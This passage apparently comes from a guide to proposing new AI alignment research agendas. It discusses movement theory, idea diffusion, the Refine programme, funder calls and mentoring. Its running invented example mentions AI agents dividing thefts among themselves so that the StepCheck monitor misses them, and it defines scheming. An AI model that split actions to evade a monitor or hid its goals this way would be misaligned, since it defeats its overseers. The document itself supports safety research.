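The model treats the three factors as independent, but a harsh opening might put off exactly the people who are able to start, such as StepCheck's developers. It counts every adopter equally, although one who stays for three years and trains others is worth more than ten who try the code once. It leaves out the effort each opening takes to produce, any damage to the proposer's relations with the people they criticise, and readers whom the critique persuades to give up on monitoring altogether.

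The table also doesn't show whether the agenda is any good. If FileTrail's basic idea were wrong, the most successful opening would lead forty people to work on a flawed agenda.

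## Finding collaborators and funding

The toy model of adopters starts with a fixed number of readers. In practice, that number depends on whom the proposer knows, and the share who can start work on the agenda depends partly on who will pay them. One sociological theory of how new research programmes get people and money compares these programmes with protest movements.

### Research programmes as movements

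*A general theory of scientific/intellectual movements* (Frickel and Gross, 2005) is about why some new programmes gain followers and a secure place in their field. It defines these movements as collective efforts to pursue programmes that others in the field resist. By that definition, an agenda that asks people to stop improving monitors and do something else is at least an attempt at a movement, while a small monitor improvement that everyone welcomes is ordinary research.

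The theory makes four claims:

1. *Complaints*: a movement is more likely to emerge when high-status people are unhappy with the main tendencies in their field.
2. *Resources*: it is more likely to succeed when it can get jobs, research money and prestige.
3. *Meeting places*: it is more likely to succeed when its members have regular contact with potential recruits, for instance in laboratories, departments and research retreats.
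4. *Framing*: its success depends on presenting its ideas in ways that fit what people in the field already care about.

According to the theory, complaints affect whether a movement starts, while resources, meeting places and framing affect whether it succeeds. Criticism therefore matters mainly at the beginning, and mainly when the critics already have standing, because breaking with the mainstream is risky and established people can more easily bear the risk. The four critique-first alignment agendas all came from people with an audience, which is consistent with the theory, but four hand-picked cases can't test it.

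An unknown proposer can still build on criticisms that other people have already made. In 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said publicly that nobody knew how much improvements in sparse autoencoder scores mattered. A newcomer with a task that measured this would not have needed to make the criticism themselves.

Resources and meeting places mostly favour constructive work, because recruits need something to work on. However, MIRI and LawZero both raised millions of dollars after opening mainly with critique. Framing could help either kind of opening. *R5* (2023), a set of reading notes on the article, adds that movements need a positive vision to attract people and that rival movements are rarely just opposed to each other.

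In July 2014, five months before MIRI published its first technical agenda, its director interviewed Frickel about the theory (Muehlhauser 2014, *Scott Frickel on intellectual movements*). Frickel says the obvious users of the theory would be academics who want to change the direction of their field. He thinks a new idea is necessary but succeeds because its champions organise support and build alliances, and that people are largely mistaken to believe that the best new ideas drive science.

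Frickel's main example is the climate change denial movement, which succeeded despite being wrong. Its members organised before climate scientists did, and they blocked meaningful American policy on emissions.

The evidence for the propositions comes from case studies. Frickel told Muehlhauser that case studies by design don't produce general knowledge. He wanted to see comparisons across disciplines, countries and periods, but hadn't yet worked out how to identify movements systematically enough to make them. *Mechanisms and intellectual movements*, a blog post about the article, notes that Frickel and Gross deliberately included failed movements, which makes their cases better than a collection of success stories. But its author thinks "general theory" is too grand a name for a list of helpful conditions, with little about how particular institutions or networks affected whether movements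 succeeded.

The framing claim also has a weakness that Benford saw in research on protest movements. Once a movement has won, it is easy to credit its message for its success.

### Following new ideas through 38 million papers

Cheng, Smith and colleagues (2023) tested several related claims on a much larger scale in *How New Ideas Diffuse in Science*. They used software to pick out meaningful phrases from the titles and abstracts of 38.6 million articles, then kept the 56,540 phrases that first appeared between 1993 and 2016. Not all of these are ideas in the usual sense, since they include "Harry Potter" and "Hurricane Katrina" as well as "CRISPR" and "dark energy".

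The team measured spread by counting the articles that used each phrase in the following year. Unlike a citation count, this includes articles that use an idea without citing its source. Phrases averaged about 21 articles a year, but most appeared in fewer, and the most popular appeared in 4,703.

The statistical model multiplies the expected number of articles by *e*^*b* for each one-standard-deviation increase in some feature of the idea, where *b* is the estimated effect. For consistent usage *b* was 0.427, and *e*^0.427 is about 1.53, so the expected number of articles rises by 53%. The other estimates work the same way:

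| Feature of the idea this year | Articles next year |
|---|---|
| Authors use it with the same other terms as last year | +53% |
| The terms around it belong to one area of research | +25% |
| The terms around it are widely used | +15% |
| Its authors have written papers with one another | −15% |
| Its authors are central in networks of co-authors | +5% |
| The same authors keep using it | +2% |

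Well-connected authors helped, but how people used the idea seemed to matter much more. For an agenda on hidden goals, consistent usage would require outside groups to mean the same thing by "hidden goal". If one group uses it for a planted behaviour, another for a loose habit and another for an explicit plan, readers will struggle to combine their results. A shared set of test models would help more than a definition, because every group that used the models would be studying the same thing.

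The negative figure for co-authors is a reason to look for early users in separate groups. Three people at one laboratory may be easier to persuade, but they talk to many of the same colleagues.

Cheng and colleagues used Frickel and Gross's movement theory to predict that ideas with persistent champions would spread further, but the effect of loyal authors was negligible, at 2%. However, they measured persistence only by whether the same people kept publishing with the phrase. Someone who stopped writing papers and spent the year teaching a course on the idea would have counted as a champion who had quit.

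The two estimates that look most useful may partly have cause and effect reversed. "Gene ontology", a shared vocabulary for describing what genes do, started in 1999 with one paper whose 11 authors had all worked together. By 2016 it had 6,154 authors in a year, and the share of possible pairs who had collaborated was 0.0009. Most pairs in a group that large could not have written papers together, so popularity itself lowers the share. Popularity probably makes usage look steadier too. When a phrase appears in only three papers a year, the terms it appears with can change by chance, but over nine hundred papers these changes average out.

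Cheng and colleagues used each year's features to predict the next year's articles, but did not control for the current number of articles. Some of the 53% and the 15% could therefore just reflect that ideas popular one year are usually popular the next. The table is better evidence of what successful ideas look like than of how to make an idea succeed.

The differences were also small at first. In an idea's first seven years, more consistent usage was associated with one to three extra articles a year, compared with about 15 after two decades. Few alignment agendas are old enough for the larger difference to apply.

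Positive or negative language in the surrounding abstracts changed later use by less than 1%, but this is very weak evidence about whether to open with a critique. The software scored emotional words, so an abstract about pain or death can score as negative without criticising anyone. It would also miss most academic criticism, which tends to be polite.

Plain wording had a somewhat larger effect, about 9%. *The Decline in the Transmission of Scientific Ideas* (Berkes and Gaetani, 2026) studied this in biomedicine by measuring how much papers adopting a new concept differed from those that introduced it. Concepts from 2009 spread about half a standard deviation less widely than concepts from 1980, and concepts introduced in common words reached more distant fields.

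Berkes and Gaetani describe a trade-off, though, in which plain language helps readers in distant fields follow an idea but gives up precision that close colleagues need. A proposer should probably keep the technical terms when asking interpretability researchers to use a probe, but spend a page explaining them when recruiting statisticians or psychologists.

### Working near a famous researcher

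A famous founder can attract people to an agenda but put off those who would take it in another direction. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) studied this using the deaths of 452 leading life scientists who were still doing research when they died between 1975 and 2003. It compared 3,076 narrow subfields in which they had been working to 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive.

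After a star died, their former co-authors published 20.7% fewer papers in the subfield than expected from the comparison group. People who had never worked with the star published 8.6% more. This group was much larger, so within about five years its extra papers made up for the co-authors' decline.

The extra papers were unusually good, at least judging by citations. The number among the most-cited 1% of biomedical papers rose by about 38%, while the number in the bottom quarter fell slightly. The extra papers came mostly from outsiders who had published little or nothing in the subfield. These newcomers worked on its central questions, but they drew on more recent research and often didn't cite the star. Azoulay and colleagues found no sign in the disruption index that the newcomers had overturned the subfield.

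Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders held back because they were reluctant to challenge someone so eminent. Few of the stars held positions from which they could block rivals. In the five years before they died, only three of the 452 sat on the panels that judge grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health, and only three edited journals. Where the star had been especially highly cited, outsiders' papers rose by 13%, compared with 4% elsewhere. Outsiders also seemed to enter less often where the star's collaborators controlled more of the funding or worked closely together, though many of those comparisons are too imprecise to be conclusive.

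This is a modest argument for leading with constructive work when proposing an agenda close to a famous researcher's. The successful newcomers brought new tools to the subfield's own questions, and a proposer can do that while the famous researcher is alive and possibly interested. A proposer who opens by saying the researcher is wrong starts the confrontation that outsiders apparently avoided. However, the study didn't record whether any of the papers criticised the star researcher, so some of the newcomers may have been harsh.

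These newcomers moved from other subjects and wrote no more papers in total than before, so those subjects lost the papers they would have written there. A new alignment agenda that attracts five experienced researchers usually takes them from five other projects, which is good only if the new work is better.

Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings outside the life sciences, and alignment is a particularly doubtful case. American medical schools had more than 200,000 faculty members in 2015, while alignment and its neighbouring technical areas have perhaps 600 people. Alignment researchers also leave agendas far more often by changing jobs than by dying. A founder's departure might open up an agenda in a similar way, but founders often leave because the work is going badly, and outsiders would notice that too.

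### Refine

In 2022 the alignment company Conjecture used a programme called Refine to try to produce new research agendas. Adam Shimi, who ran it, thought that existing training put newcomers under specialists who passed on their own view of the problem. Refine instead gave five people a stipend, housing and three months to develop their own ideas. They spent two weeks studying the philosophy and history of science and why alignment is hard, then ten weeks proposing ideas, getting feedback and writing. Shimi, a generalist, gave the feedback himself.

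Refine was meant to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own. In *What I Learned Running Refine*, Shimi judged that none of the five participants had become one. Two were pursuing their own ideas, but these were fairly close to established approaches. One was still developing an agenda, one had found a neglected way to help the field grow, and one wanted more training before working on alignment.

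Shimi blamed the programme's design. He had advertised on websites and chat groups for effective altruists and rationalists, two communities with a long-standing interest in AI risk, so he was unlikely to attract a linguist or a sociologist. He also thought he should have selected more strictly for people who could generate ideas, change their minds, put up with the difficulties of independent research and start on alignment immediately. Each participant needed to improve on at least one of these.

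His third explanation was about the teaching. Looking back, he would have started with a broad tour of existing research, exercises such as writing out how a project would reduce the danger, and an early effort to find as many flaws as possible in people's models of alignment. Such criticism is useful even if it never appears in the published proposal, because a participant who finds a flaw in week two can spend the next ten weeks on something else.

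Five people are too few to show that the idea can't work. If each participant had a 20% chance of producing a radically new agenda, all five would fail about a third of the time, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33. At 10%, which seems generous for three months' work, the chance that all five fail is 59%. Another alignment researcher thought Shimi's standard was too harsh, because even a well-run programme would mostly produce variations on existing approaches. Shimi also made his count only a few weeks after the programme ended.

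By other measures Refine did quite well. The participants published around 25 posts on the Alignment Forum and met many researchers. Several established researchers told Shimi that the participants had come to understand the problem deeply, though some of them had already known it well. Other feedback was negative. In the leaving survey, all five participants said they would highly recommend the programme and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. People tend to be generous in such surveys after three months in a small, supportive group, but these participants did have an alternative to compare it with.

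Shimi ended Refine after one cohort, partly because he had come to doubt its goal of training people to invent agendas. He thought this left the hard question of what would solve alignment to the next generation, and he wanted to work on his own ideas about that question. He also thought other programmes were now doing much of what he had wanted, except recruiting people with very different backgrounds.

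Refine suggests that a useful variation on an existing agenda is a more realistic goal for a newcomer in three months than a radically new one. It doesn't compare critique with constructive work, since nobody assigned the participants to one or the other.

### What funders ask for

Open Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals* (2025) offered about $40 million over five months for technical safety research, with grants typically ranging from $50,000 to $5 million. It listed 21 research areas, marking eight as ones the funder was especially keen on and three as having a high bar.

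A proposer who leads with critique might hope to apply under two of the dagger areas, conceptual research on the risks from powerful AI and "new moonshots" for aligning systems far more capable than people. Open Philanthropy wanted entirely new agendas because it accepted that all the approaches under discussion might be inadequate for such systems. But it set a higher bar for these agendas than for, say, new ways of finding inputs that make a model misbehave. It also asked applicants to explain how their agenda would deal with scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' goals while pursuing others.

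A high bar is reasonable when a funder can't easily tell a brilliant new agenda from a hopeless one. Open Philanthropy also admitted that its list favoured areas its evaluators already knew, and said it expected to fund some work outside the list. A proposer with an unfamiliar idea may therefore do better to seek funding for one familiar experiment. The hidden-goal probe, for example, could have gone under "activation monitoring", which had no star, or under practical applications of interpretability, which had a star and named probing explicitly.

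The starred description included the criticism that researchers had found few cases where interpretability beat methods that don't look inside the model. Critics had been saying much the same since at least 2023, though it's unclear whether they influenced the call.

The first step was a 300-word expression of interest, with a reply due within two weeks. Three hundred words is roughly the length of two of the sample openings for StepCheck and FileTrail plus a budget. An applicant who uses 200 words on the failures of other methods has little room to say what they would do.

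The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that researches the safety of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025. Applications began with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and a timeline, and 200 on the budget, according to AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*. The problem statement could cover what the problem is, why it matters, how the applicant would solve it and what is new. If an applicant gave those four topics equal space, the problem and its importance would take up 250 of the 1,200 words, or about a fifth.

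UK AISI judged these applications on five criteria. Here is how the invented monitoring agenda might have done on each, first with only the critique and then with FileTrail:

| Criterion | Critique of StepCheck only | FileTrail and its test cases |
|---|---|---|
| Relevant | Monitors miss thefts that agents divide among themselves | The same |
| Feasible | A plan to design a better monitor | A monitor that already catches 31 of 40 divided thefts |
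| Innovative | A fault that others have overlooked | The fault, and a new way of grouping actions |
| Actionable | A warning to companies that use StepCheck | Code that those companies can try |
| Team likely to deliver | Earlier publications | Earlier publications and a working pilot |

The critique does as well as the full proposal on relevance and reasonably well on innovation, which the guidance defined as going beyond incremental improvements. It is weakest on feasibility and the team's ability to deliver, and a small experiment would help with both. Applicants were also asked to list up to five earlier pieces of relevant work, and a published test of StepCheck would be a stronger entry than an essay about it.

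These documents show what the funders asked for, which may differ from what persuaded them. An evaluator could score a proposal highly on all five criteria and still prefer a competing one because its author explained the danger better.

UK AISI's research agenda was most detailed on scalable oversight and debate, a method in which AI systems argue with each other in front of a judge. When it announced the project, AISI said it wanted to develop other areas to the same level and would consider proposals on problems it hadn't listed. It also gave shortlisted applicants four weeks to improve their proposals with a research sponsor, which could help someone whose idea was good but badly explained.

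AISI required applicants to name an organisation and normally paid monthly in arrears, so a newcomer without an employer might have needed a university or non-profit to host the work and cover the first month's costs. Finding a host before writing the proposal could matter more than whether the proposal opened with critique or constructive work.

UK AISI's *The Alignment Project* reports that the project's first round, now closed, gave more than £27 million to over 60 projects, or roughly £450,000 each. AISI said it was unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants. The Open Philanthropy call also closed, in 2025, so a proposer should treat both as examples of what funders want and check for current calls.

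### Mentors and the projects they offer

Many newcomers first learn about an agenda from a mentor. A commenter on Shimi's post described MATS as an apprenticeship in which each participant works with one mentor, while Refine's participants had no specialist to follow. A participant in the 2021–22 MATS pilot remembered it as more open-ended than later rounds. The commenter also had the impression that MATS favoured applicants with earlier alignment work or connections in the field. Such a preference makes sense if the aim is to find people who will do well, but it tends to bring in people who already hold the field's usual assumptions.

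Apprenticeship helps newcomers because the mentor has already chosen a problem that fits into a few months, knows which mistakes to expect and can write a reference afterwards. In Fujimura's terms, the mentor has done most of the work of making the problem doable. But apprenticeship also sends most newcomers to established agendas, including some who might have preferred a new one if anyone had offered it.

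A proposer who wants fellows usually has to persuade a mentor first. StepCheck's developers might well offer a project that runs FileTrail alongside their own monitor to try to reduce false alarms. They are much less likely to advertise one called "Why StepCheck cannot work", even if they privately have doubts. A mentor with no stake in StepCheck might take the critical project, but would still want to know what the fellow could finish during the placement.

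The proposer can make this easier by writing the project description themselves. It should include a task for the first week, the data and computing power the project needs, and a result that would be worth reporting even if FileTrail failed. The proposer should also offer to answer the fellow's questions, because the mentor won't know the method well. They should look for a follow-on grant before the fellowship starts, since a fellow who enjoys the work may otherwise leave for a job on another agenda.
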